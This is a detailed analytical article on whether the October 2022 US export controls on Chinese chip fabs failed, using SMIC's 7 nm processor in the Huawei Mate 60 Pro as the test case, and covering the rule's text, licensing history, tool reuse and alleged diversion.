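# SMIC's 7 nm chip in the Huawei Mate 60 Pro as a test of the 2022 US fab controls

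## Chip generations and the fab rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted the supply of equipment, parts and expertise to Chinese plants that make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, the restrictions applied to the 16/14 nanometre (nm) generation and anything more advanced. On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro. A teardown in September showed that its main processor was a 7 nm-class chip from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese manufacturer that had to work without the industry's most advanced chip-printing machines. Less than a year after the rules were issued, a Chinese company was therefore supplying chips well beyond the 14 nm threshold for a mass-market product. People have disagreed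 since then about whether the controls failed, came too late or did roughly what could have been expected, largely because they disagree about what the controls were for.

### Companies, chips and nodes

Huawei makes telecoms networks and phones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips but relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, to manufacture them. The world's leading foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and the most advanced logic foundry in China is SMIC. Both buy chip-printing machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

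In late 2018, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study of the Mate 60 Pro by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, the list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. In 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign plants make with US technology, and Huawei lost TSMC as its supplier.

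A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, print a pattern over it, etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed, and then start on the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps over two or three months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, which a saw cuts into separate dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

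Engineers group chip manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, named in nanometres, such as 28, 14, 7 and 5 nm. The number once matched the size of a real feature on the chip, but it stopped matching any measurement decades ago. On TSMC's 7 nm process, the tightest wires are 40 nm apart, centre to centre. In 2021 Intel renamed its upcoming 10 nm process "Intel 7" because its transistors were packed about as closely as those on its rivals' 7 nm chips. Node names are still useful for ranking one company's processes and for rough comparison between companies, but they make a poor legal threshold because the company that sells the process also picks the name. SMIC calls its first two 7 nm-class processes N+1 and N+2.

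The shape of the transistor is harder to relabel. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a channel. In the older, planar design, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top. As channels got shorter, current began to leak through them even when the switch was off, so manufacturers stood the channel up as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around three of its sides. This design is called a FinFET (FET stands for field-effect transistor). A later design, gate-all-around, surrounds the channel completely. CSIS notes that SMIC had a 14 nm FinFET process on sale in 2019, so SMIC was already past the threshold that BIS set three years later.

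Lithography is the printing step, in which light passes through or bounces off a patterned mask and onto a light-sensitive coating. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the kind used for these nodes, send light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water to sharpen the image. A single DUV exposure cannot print the finest lines of a 7 nm chip, so a fab that has only DUV must build them up in several rounds. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print such lines in one exposure. ASML is the only company that makes complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept them out of China. EUV makes 7 nm chips much easier to produce but is not required, and TSMC made its own first 7 nm chips, in 2018, with DUV machines.

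### The fab provisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote the rule as an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern most American exports. One half covers AI chips and supercomputers, and the other covers fabs. The fab half took effect first, most of it on the day of release, with no prior comment period. Goods already on the dock or at sea had until 7 November to arrive without a new licence. The rule covered Hong Kong from the start, and the Bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) records that it was extended to Macau on 17 January 2023.

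At the centre of the fab half is a new section of the regulations, 744.23. It forbids anyone to send an item "subject to the EAR" to China without a licence when they know that the item is for developing or producing chips at a fab there that makes any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at a node of 16/14 nm or less;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, at 18 nm half-pitch or less (half-pitch is half the distance between repeating lines);
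- NAND flash, the memory that keeps data with the power off, with 128 layers or more.

Broadly, an item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, if it is of US origin and located anywhere in the world, or if it is foreign but either has enough American content or, in certain cases, is the product of American technology.

This is an end-use rule rather than a list of forbidden goods, so the same etching machine can go freely to one fab and need a licence for another. "Any item" includes even a spare valve. The restriction covers the whole fab, so once a plant makes a single product advanced enough to meet the rule's threshold, American parts for its older products need a licence too.

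For logic, the wording differs a little from the way BIS described it in public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of 7 October, has a single condition: chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below. The regulation has two conditions with an "or" between them. The gap is small in practice, since SMIC's first FinFETs were 14 nm anyway, but the regulation is the sturdier of the two. A foundry can call its process whatever it likes, and the fins will still show up under an electron microscope. (The odd "16/14" reflects the naming problem too. TSMC called its first FinFET process 16 nm, while Samsung and SMIC called theirs 14.)

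BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, and no licence exceptions apply. Fabs in China that belong to American or allied companies get case-by-case review under the advanced-fab provision, so the presumption of denial mainly affects Chinese-owned plants. BIS expected its new chipmaking end-use controls to add only 25 applications a year, presumably because few sellers would apply for a licence they expected it to refuse.

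Under the BIS rules, a seller also needs a licence if it knows its goods are bound for chip production at a Chinese fab but cannot tell which side of the thresholds that fab is on. This applies to chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled items. A toolmaker can therefore ship without a licence under this section only if it has grounds to think the fab makes only older chips. Those grounds come largely from the buyer, and much of the later argument about how SMIC got its tools concerns this reliance on buyers.

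The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. NYU's compliance and enforcement blog dates this standard to 1996. For fabs, BIS told exporters to get a statement of end use from the customer and weigh it with all other available information. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing for exporters, said a seller should look harder if, for example, a customer orders equipment for a supposedly unrestricted fab and the seller knows that the equipment is specially designed for production at the restricted levels. But most chipmaking tools can be used at more than one node. People in the industry told CSIS that a fab moving from 14 nm to 10 nm or below can sometimes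 reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment. A seller with a signed statement, an ordinary tool and no other warning signs may well not have "knowledge" of a restricted end use.

The definition of "facility" matters just as much, because the control depends on what happens inside one. The EAR defines it as a building or outdoor area where people use an item for a particular purpose. Exporters asked how the rule applied to a campus with 14 nm work in one building and 28 nm work in the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted three weeks after the rule, that each building is a separate facility. If a building has both kinds of line, the whole building is restricted. To supply an unrestricted building next door, the seller only has to "exercise sufficient due diligence" to make sure that the goods stay there. Plants that only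 test or package finished chips are outside the definition. CSIS concluded that all American shipments to SMIC's two advanced Shanghai fabs, SN1 and SN2, needed to stop, while its other fabs could keep buying from suppliers who did their checks. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that BIS later made clear that research fabs count even if they produce nothing in volume.

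Machines listed under code 3B090 need a licence for any destination in China, whatever the fab makes. The list has eleven entries, all for deposition machines, which lay down films, and none for lithography or etching machines. The entries often specify exact temperatures and pressures. They cover machines that plate wafers with cobalt, fill narrow holes with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps wider than 3 nm, line copper wiring with cobalt or ruthenium, or lay down the metal that sets the voltage at which a transistor switches. Parts specially designed for these machines are also listed. For Chinese-owned fabs, licence applications faced a presumption of denial, so the requirement amounted to a ban. Kendler said these tools were chosen because they were essential to high-end chips and only the United States produced them, which meant that no Japanese or Dutch company could immediately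 supply a substitute.

Much of the equipment in Chinese fabs is Dutch, Japanese or Korean and may not be subject to the EAR, so BIS restricted what "U.S. persons" could do with it. Under a revised section 744.6, a U.S. person needs a licence to ship such foreign items to a fab over the thresholds, to facilitate the shipment, or to service the items there. The same rule applies to foreign chipmaking items when the person does not know what the fab makes, and to foreign machines that match the 3B090 list at any Chinese fab. U.S. persons include citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or similar protection, wherever they live, as well as companies organised under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. From 12 October 2022, an American engineer in Shanghai could not repair a Dutch lithography machine at a 14 nm fab without a US licence.

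The legal basis for this licence requirement was indirect. Congress had let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control Americans' activities connected with nuclear weapons, missiles and a few similar ends, which do not include making phone chips. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could end up in such programmes and that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to know which ones would. It therefore required the licence even where the American involved could not determine the final use. In its October answers, BIS limited the requirement to people who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment. This was narrower than the first reading of the provision, that every American at an advanced Chinese fab had to stop work. BIS excluded clerical staff and, more importantly, people whose development or production work does not directly involve supplying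 or servicing particular items.

Two other provisions affected what SMIC could do next. BIS required a licence for anything subject to the EAR that the sender knows will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, so that Chinese toolmakers could not easily build replacement equipment from American components. BIS also kept the power to notify a company by letter that its exports to a particular customer now need a licence. A company that receives such a letter can no longer argue that it did not know those exports were covered.

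### What the rule was for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for the rule. It wrote that advanced chips help China to model nuclear explosions, design missiles, speed up military decisions and run surveillance, and that it meant to limit China's ability to make chips for such purposes. In one sentence it went further and called the ability to produce these chips "indigenously within China" contrary to US interests. Read literally, that sentence makes SMIC's 14 nm line, by then three years old, a problem in itself.

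The broader doctrine came from the White House three weeks before the rule, when Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the old "sliding scale", under which it was enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Kendler used the same words to describe the aim of the October measures. The intent is clear, but it is no use as a standard for judging results, because there is no way to tell whether a given lead is the largest possible.

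Analysts have read more definite aims into the rule, and CSIS's work alone suggests four. These aims overlap, and officials may well have held several at once, but each implies a different standard for judging whether the rule worked.

BIS may have wanted the October rule to freeze SMIC's capability at its existing level. CSIS describes the earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC as an attempt to stop them at 10 nm and sees the same purpose in the October rule, but SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. A freeze in October could therefore only have meant holding SMIC to simple 7 nm chips like those, which lack the dense blocks of memory in a phone processor. If that was the aim, the Mate 60 Pro alone is nearly enough to show that the rule failed. In the rule's defence, SMIC had been working on N+2, the process used to make the phone's chip, since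 at least early 2020, so some of its apparent progress after the rule came from work begun earlier.

In CSIS's main, harsher reading, the Biden administration set out to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level before 14 nm. It would do this by denying the advanced lines spare parts, software updates, maintenance and advice until their owners shut them down or switched them to older products. The text of the rule supports this reading better than it supports a freeze, because BIS put the threshold at a node SMIC had already reached and covered repairs as well as new machines. Sullivan, speaking of the sanctions on Russia, had also praised export controls as a way to degrade an adversary's capabilities over time. The aim was plausible, since YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND flash, had to give up plans for a 232-layer product, at least for a while. It is the most demanding of the four aims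 because SMIC would have had to lose both its 14 nm and its 7 nm production.

Slowing SMIC down is a more modest goal, and success is much harder to check. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018, and SMIC's phone processor reached the shops in 2023, but the rule was in force for less than one of those five years, so the gap is poor evidence of its effect. Measuring the effect would mean comparing SMIC's output with what it would have made, by 2023 and afterwards, if American suppliers had been free to serve it. Nobody can observe that, and a working phone is consistent with a long delay or none, so estimates have to rest on how many wafers SMIC produced, how many dies on them worked, what they cost and how long the next node took.

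The last possible aim, and the one closest to BIS's stated reasons, is to keep China from making its own AI chips. The other half of the October rule stopped the sale to China of AI processors above a certain performance, and CSIS reads the fab half as meant to stop Chinese companies from making substitutes. If that was the aim, the Mate 60 Pro matters as a sign of what SMIC's process could do, and its sales hardly matter. An AI processor is a far larger die than a phone processor, so fewer fit on a wafer and a stray defect is more likely to ruin each one. A foundry that can keep a phone maker supplied may still produce few AI processors. The controls' success would depend on how many competitive AI chips Chinese fabs can deliver in a year, which nobody could work out from the phone in September 2023.

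## How SMIC equipped a 7 nm line, 2017 to August 2023

SMIC bought the equipment for its 7 nm line mostly in the open, from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. As far as anyone has shown, most of those purchases were legal when SMIC made them. Governments restricted part of this trade in 2020 and extended the restrictions in 2022 and 2023. Each time, SMIC already owned much of the newly restricted equipment or could get it from a seller the new rules didn't cover. Fabs keep their machines for many years, so the purchase dates matter as much as the wording of the rules.

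### Two fabs in Shanghai

In 2017 SMIC announced SN1 and SN2, two fabs on a single campus. SN1 makes 14 nm chips. Its capacity was 3,000 wafers per month in late 2019, 6,000 in June 2020 and, by SMIC's own account, 15,000 at the end of that year. According to CSIS, which collected these figures, SMIC was aiming for 35,000 by the end of 2022. SN2 houses SMIC's most advanced research and its first 7 nm production. In June 2020 a Chinese investment firm, Guolian Securities, reported that SMIC planned 7 nm capacity of 35,000 wafers per month there, but gave no date. The plan for a large 7 nm fab was therefore public six months before the US government put SMIC on its Entity List.

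American toolmakers supplied a good part of the equipment, and in these years they seldom needed an export licence. One of the largest is Applied Materials. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), SMIC bought 180 of its machines between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. Most of the machines required no licence, and many are still running. In September 2020 SMIC considered Applied Materials its "most important business partner and ally in the semiconductor industry".

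One important sale, of ASML's EUV machines, did fall through. People in the industry told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship the machines to China and that SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories such as IMEC, a Belgian research centre. EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control pact among some forty countries, so the Dutch government could block the sale by withholding a licence. The Trump administration reportedly secured an informal agreement to do so in early 2020, and the Dutch defence ministry strongly supported it. This is the only early control that held, and it has made it harder for SMIC to advance beyond 7 nm. SMIC could still make 7 nm chips with DUV machines, as TSMC had done.

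### "Uniquely required"

On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that certain goods bound for SMIC now needed a licence, because of the risk of military use in China. On 18 December BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the restrictions would keep SMIC from using American technology "to enable indigenous advanced technology levels" in support of China's military (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020).

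BIS set a fairly lenient policy for reviewing licence applications to supply SMIC. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) established a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors" at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and case-by-case review for everything else. Sixty of the other organisations and people that BIS listed the same day faced a presumption of denial on all items.

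BIS did not define "uniquely required", so exporters had to work out its meaning themselves. Orrick's *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), a law firm's note to its clients, starts from the definition of "required" technology already in the EAR. Under that definition, technology is required for a level of performance if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching it, even if it has other uses. Orrick's example is a car that can go 300 miles an hour. The car needs tires and fuel to reach that speed, but only the engine is "required" in the legal sense, even though it also runs at lower speeds. If "uniquely" is to add anything, it must exclude that engine and cover only one that runs at 300 miles an hour and no other speed. Applied to chips, the phrase would cover a machine that works at 10 nm and below but is no use at 14 nm.

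Hardly any machines are uniquely required for making chips at 10 nm and below. BIS gave conflicting guidance on tools that could be used both above and below that line. Orrick reports that a senior official told the industry on one occasion that such tools would get case-by-case review, and on another that they counted as uniquely required. Suppliers took the reading that suited them. They correctly pointed out in their applications that the equipment also made older chips, and the Commerce Department frequently approved the sale. In CSIS's judgement, the wording definitely blocked almost nothing except EUV equipment, which comes mainly from non-American companies and which the Dutch were already withholding. BIS kept the phrase "uniquely required" until December 2024, when it moved SMIC to a presumption of denial for nearly everything (Holland & Knight, 2024).

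In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release the licensing figures for the first months, from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. In that period BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, and turned down fewer than one application in ten, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021).

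SMIC cannot have received $42 billion worth of equipment, though people often quote the figure as if it had. Applied Materials, its most important partner, had sold it $1.4 billion worth of machines in five years, and in mid-2022 China as a whole was importing chipmaking machines at a rate of about $17 billion a year. The $42 billion is the value of licences, which permit sales, generally for four years. The Commerce Department told Reuters that companies use only about half of the licences they get (*Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*, Reuters story in Deccan Herald). BIS objected that an "arbitrary snapshot" of approvals could not show whether its policy worked (*Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*, Bloomberg).

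That objection is fair about the dollar figure, but the approval rate is harder to dismiss because it fits the narrow reading of "uniquely required". According to the Reuters story in the Deccan Herald, 121 of the 188 licences covered non-sensitive goods, which needed a licence only because SMIC was on the list. But "non-sensitive" is a legal category and a poor guide to whether the goods are useful at 7 nm. Most of the machines that Applied Materials had sold to SMIC before 2020 had needed no licence either. Industry sources told CSIS that officials became stricter after August 2021, typically refusing nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs.

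The licence figures also leave out equipment that never needed a licence. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, and a machine built there was subject to American rules only if controlled US content made up more than 25 percent of it, as Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*, another law firm's note, explains. A company could sell SMIC a foreign-built machine below that threshold without a US licence. After the October 2022 rule it could still do so, but only if no U.S. person took part. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of an etching chamber for the newest kind of transistor. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, could not ship it to China from its US factories but could legally sell it from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab.

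### Applied Materials' detour through South Korea

Moving production abroad was legal only if the company really moved it. Applied Materials did not meet this condition with its ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It built the core of each implanter in Gloucester, Massachusetts. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese customers, its trade compliance staff began planning a "dual-build" process to shift part of the work to a subsidiary in South Korea. The company made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester to SMIC on 21 September, four days before the BIS letter. The day after the letter, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

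When SMIC ordered an implanter, workers in Gloucester partly built the machine's modules, and the manufacturer shipped them to Korea with almost all the parts still to be fitted. Staff there finished and tested the modules, then sent them to China. The outer enclosure and the unit that connects the machine to the rest of the fab came from Singapore, as they always had, and were not subject to American rules.

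Applied Materials believed that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment and so made it foreign. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS concluded that the implanters had been American throughout, because production began in Massachusetts on an order from SMIC and nearly every part came from there. The company had stressed the hours of labour done in Korea, which BIS considered irrelevant. The company also could not rely on the 25 percent threshold, which applies to foreign machines with American parts, because these were American machines that workers in Korea had finished assembling.

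Between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters in this way, worth about $118 million, and attempted two more shipments. It later admitted the conduct. On 12 February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods. The penalty was the legal maximum and the second-highest in the agency's history. The company must also audit its exports of chip equipment to China twice. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can activate a suspended three-year ban on its exports. The employees and executives responsible no longer work at the company. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

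Despite the large penalty, the case is only loosely connected to the Mate 60 Pro. The implanters went to six SMIC subsidiaries. One belongs to the Shanghai campus where SN1 and SN2 stand, but others are in Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen, and SMIC said its Beijing expansion needed implanters most urgently. All the completed shipments came before October 2022, so they broke the Entity List rules, not the later fab rule. BIS might have licensed them, since the implanters fell into the category it reviewed case by case. Applied Materials had applied for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but it went ahead with the Korean route because the answers were slow and it feared losing the customer.

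The company's internal messages also show that the control had some effect. From late September 2020 until March 2021 SMIC apparently got none of these implanters from its main supplier, and it complained that the shortage was holding up an expansion. In January 2021 a manager at Applied Materials warned that "SMIC has several of our competitors knocking on their door". A licence requirement with no foreign counterpart could delay a fab for some months but not do much more, because foreign competitors could quickly produce most of what Applied Materials sold to SMIC, as the company knew.

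### The bitcoin chip

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that buys chips and takes them apart, identified a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine made by MinerVa. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* describes the chip as the most advanced SMIC product TechInsights had seen. At first the firm wrote only that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with small logic and memory cells. It became more confident that this was 7 nm technology after comparing the chip with TSMC's and finding similarities.

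The title of that second notice, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is misleading. SMIC lacked the most advanced Western machines, above all EUV scanners, but had many others. Industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers together could not produce even a tenth of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. CSIS adds that no 7 nm fab anywhere operates without American technology.

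The chip itself was simple and tiny, at 19.3 square millimetres. Each mining machine held 360 of them. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, which publicised the find on 20 July 2022, also contains the most important date: MinerVa stated that the chip had been in production since July 2021. (SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 at the time. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, call it N+1, as CSIS does.)

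If MinerVa's date is right, SMIC was producing 7 nm chips fifteen months before the October 2022 rule. Even if that date is wrong, TechInsights found the chip more than two months before the rule. The rule could still have cut off parts and service for the line, but it came too late to keep SMIC from building one.

MinerVa's date of July 2021 makes the 2020 listing look even worse. The listing's stated purpose was to deny SMIC the means of making chips at 10 nm and below, and it came only seven months earlier. A wafer spends two or three months in the fab, and engineers need time before that to get a new process working. SMIC must therefore have had nearly all the machines for its first 7 nm product by the spring of 2021, and probably had most of them before BIS listed it. CSIS similarly concludes that in the years that followed, SMIC needed practice with its existing machines more than it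 needed new ones to get from mining chips to more complex chips. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC also got a good deal of technical advice from foreigners, though after October 2022 only from people who were not U.S. persons.

### Stockpiles and new sellers after October 2022

SMIC had prepared for the October 2022 rule, which in practice ended legal shipments of American equipment and parts to SN1 and SN2. It had bought heavily before and after its listing, and CSIS believes it had stockpiled many machines and possibly many spare parts. Equipment makers called such orders "non-market demand", meaning that the customer was buying for strategic reasons rather than for profit. Chipmakers elsewhere complained that Chinese orders were delaying theirs. In February 2023, during a slump in the chip market, SMIC announced that it would expand faster.

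Despite the American restrictions, it could also still buy from toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The *Financial Times* analysed Chinese customs data and found that China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

These figures are poor evidence about SMIC's 7 nm line in particular. They cover every fab in China, including the many that make older chips. They also cover the last weeks before Japan's own controls took effect in late July 2023, when Chinese buyers had good reason to hurry. They count only complete machines, which one person in the industry told CSIS hides some of the shift away from American suppliers. That person said Japanese companies were taking over sales of complete machines, while South Korean companies were taking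 over sales of subsystems and spare parts. Others said that Korean firms were also training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run fabs.

The Dutch controls started in September 2023, after the phone went on sale, and Dutch companies had until 1 January 2024 to deliver what their government had previously licensed. Japan's controls had started about a month before Huawei launched the phone. Given how long a wafer takes to process, neither set of controls can have had much effect on the first chips for the Mate 60 Pro.

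They would not have stopped the line anyway. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) point out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, another SemiAnalysis article, that China could still buy ASML's NXT:1980i series of immersion DUV scanners, the machines that do the printing. TSMC had used the original 1980i to bring its 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month. In *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, the analyst Doug O'Laughlin said that the restricted model, the 2000, differs from the 1980 mainly in its overlay, which is how accurately it lines up each printed layer with the last.

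A 7 nm fab does not need many scanners. Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion machines from ASML and would have 15 in its first 7 nm fab by mid-2024. They allowed 60 printed layers per wafer and assumed that each scanner prints 165 layers an hour, half of what ASML claims for its newest model. Fifteen scanners running nonstop would then print about 1.8 million layers a month, enough for about 30,000 wafers. Scanners stop for maintenance, but only about 40 of the 60 layers are critical, and older machines can print some of the rest. Patel, Ahmad and Xie make clear that their count of SMIC's scanners is hearsay. But T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, also estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally acquired enough DUV machines for more than 50,000 wafers a month of 14 nm and 7 nm chips combined. CSIS's sources found that estimate reasonable.

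### One set of tools for several nodes

The fab rule of October 2022 depends on the node, but most chipmaking machines can be used at more than one. Lithography determines how fine a pattern is, while most of the other machines treat the whole wafer at once, coating it with a film, washing it or measuring the result. O'Laughlin explained on ChinaTalk that a machine that deposits metal for widely spaced wires can usually do so for closely spaced ones too. An immersion scanner that prints a 28 nm layer in one exposure can also help print a 7 nm layer through several exposures, so a fab that moves to a finer node can keep its scanners, although they will process fewer wafers.

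O'Laughlin overstated this a little, since some steps at finer nodes do need special machines. That is why BIS had a list of deposition equipment to restrict for the whole of China. But 14 nm and the nodes below it can share more than 90 percent of their machines, and the industry calls this reuse capex (capital expenditure) recycling. Patel and colleagues argue that most of the machines for deposition, etching, measurement, cleaning and ion implantation at 7 nm can plausibly serve a 28 nm line as well.

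Suppose that a 7 nm line has 100 machines and that 90 of them could make 14 nm chips equally well. A government can list the other ten and stop them at the border, whatever the buyer says they are for, but this works only if the buyer doesn't already have them. SMIC was making 7 nm chips before BIS wrote its list. An order for any of the 90 shared machines looks the same whether the buyer wants to make 14 nm or 7 nm chips. A 7 nm line probably shares somewhat fewer machines with a 28 nm line, but the October rule permits 28 nm production, so the seller of each shared machine has to rely on what the buyer tells it to decide whether the sale is legal.

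The buyer's statement may be true when made and become false later. CSIS cites a February 2021 Chinese news report about a Shanghai plant, Huahong Factory No. 6, that was to start production at 28 nm and later move to 14 nm. A supplier of equipment for the 28 nm phase would have had an honest answer from its customer and still have helped equip a 14 nm fab. Suppliers can ask about future plans, but a fab can wait years before deciding whether to move to a more advanced node.

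Service engineers are the people most likely to notice a change. Toolmakers sell maintenance contracts with most of their machines, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued on ChinaTalk that an engineer often knows exactly what a machine is doing. A fab that asks for help depositing copper wires at a spacing no 14 nm process uses reveals its node. Patel did not claim to know whether suppliers had seen this and kept quiet or had failed to understand it, and O'Laughlin suggested that local Chinese staff might be doing the servicing. The October rule barred American engineers from servicing the fabs known to be advanced, so if SMIC moved a machine into one of them, the engineers who had installed it would not be there to notice.

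### Diversion, shell companies and the wafer bridge

Whether SMIC deceived its suppliers is disputed. Patel and colleagues alleged in September 2023 that it was buying machines "for 28nm" and using them for 7 nm, that its 28 nm expansion was much smaller than it claimed, and that some people at the equipment companies might be deliberately ignoring this. CSIS noted that their article gave no sources for the claim and that elsewhere they cited "rumors from China". It considered the claim at least plausible, but noted that SMIC had a large and growing number of customers for 28 nm chips.

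One CSIS source said that the diversion of American materials and spare parts was "rampant" even after October 2022, and that SMIC and other advanced fabs were deliberately breaking the end-use rule. Others called the rumours about complete machines "entirely false" and said that third parties, not American companies, were diverting parts and subsystems. Both sides thus accept that parts were reaching fabs they should not have reached, but they disagree about complete machines and who was to blame. CSIS found no proof either way and called for an immediate investigation.

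SMIC had the machines to make 7 nm chips in 2021 and could have used the same ones to make better 7 nm chips in 2023, so the phone's processor is not proof of diversion, although some commentators have treated it as such. Diversion would matter more for how many wafers SMIC could make and how long it could keep the line running, because spare parts wear out and stockpiles shrink. Evidence of such diversion would have to come from inside the fabs or from suppliers' records.

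Industry sources also told CSIS that SMIC had set up a network of shell companies and partner firms to obtain American equipment and parts. If so, SMIC was breaking American law, though suppliers that did not know they were selling to SMIC's shell companies were not. Patel similarly claimed on ChinaTalk that for a few companies on the Entity List there were ten new ones building fabs, some of them real businesses and others passing their purchases on to SMIC.

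Better evidence has since appeared for a related but legal practice, selling to affiliates or substitutes that BIS has not restricted. A buyer with an affiliate that can order in its own name has little need for a secret shell company. The 2026 order records that Applied Materials kept shipping products to unlisted SMIC affiliates after December 2020. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, used sales data from the five largest toolmakers. The committee concluded that Lam Research may have shifted some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer substitutes that BIS had not yet restricted. It did not look for illegal conduct or accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

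The most concrete allegation concerns what became known as the wafer bridge. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that an automated overhead track connected two of SMIC's fabs and could carry wafers between them. One fab was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic chips. The other officially ran only older processes and could import nearly any equipment. With such a track, SMIC could send a half-finished 7 nm wafer next door for a processing step and bring it back, without moving any machines.

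This arrangement would take advantage of the BIS guidance that each building is a separate facility. The supplier of the second building had to make reasonably sure that its machines stayed there, which they would have. Sending restricted wafers to those machines would still have violated the rule, but only if the supplier knew the wafers were travelling along the track. Tom's Hardware's *US Congressman accuses SMIC of making 7nm chips for China* reports that Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in the House, responded by recommending that the government suspend all of SMIC's licences unless China allowed a thorough audit of its facilities and records. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat physically connected buildings as one facility unless it advised them otherwise, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*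 (2024).

Patel and colleagues suspected that the two buildings were sharing something over the bridge, which is reasonable because companies do not usually build such a track and leave it empty. But SMIC could have used it for wafers at the older nodes, and the report appeared more than a year after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. The track is good evidence that SMIC was able to share machines between the two buildings, but much weaker evidence that it had done so for Huawei's phone.

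## The phone and the teardown, August and September 2023

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale around noon on Tuesday 29 August 2023, in its shops and online, for 6,999 yuan (about $960). It had not advertised the phone, and the only announcement was an open letter that presented the early sale as a celebration of 100 million Mate phones shipped, according to Caixin's *Huawei Quietly Debuts Flagship Smartphone in Effort to Ride Sales Wave* (2023). Huawei had never before sold its yearly flagship ahead of the launch event. The reported reason was online leaks, according to TechNode's *Huawei springs surprise with early sales of Mate 60 Pro* (2023). The phone sold out on Huawei's website that night, and shipping began on Sunday 3 September, according to Caixin's *New Huawei Handset Selling Fast in China as Chip Speculation Swirls* (2023).

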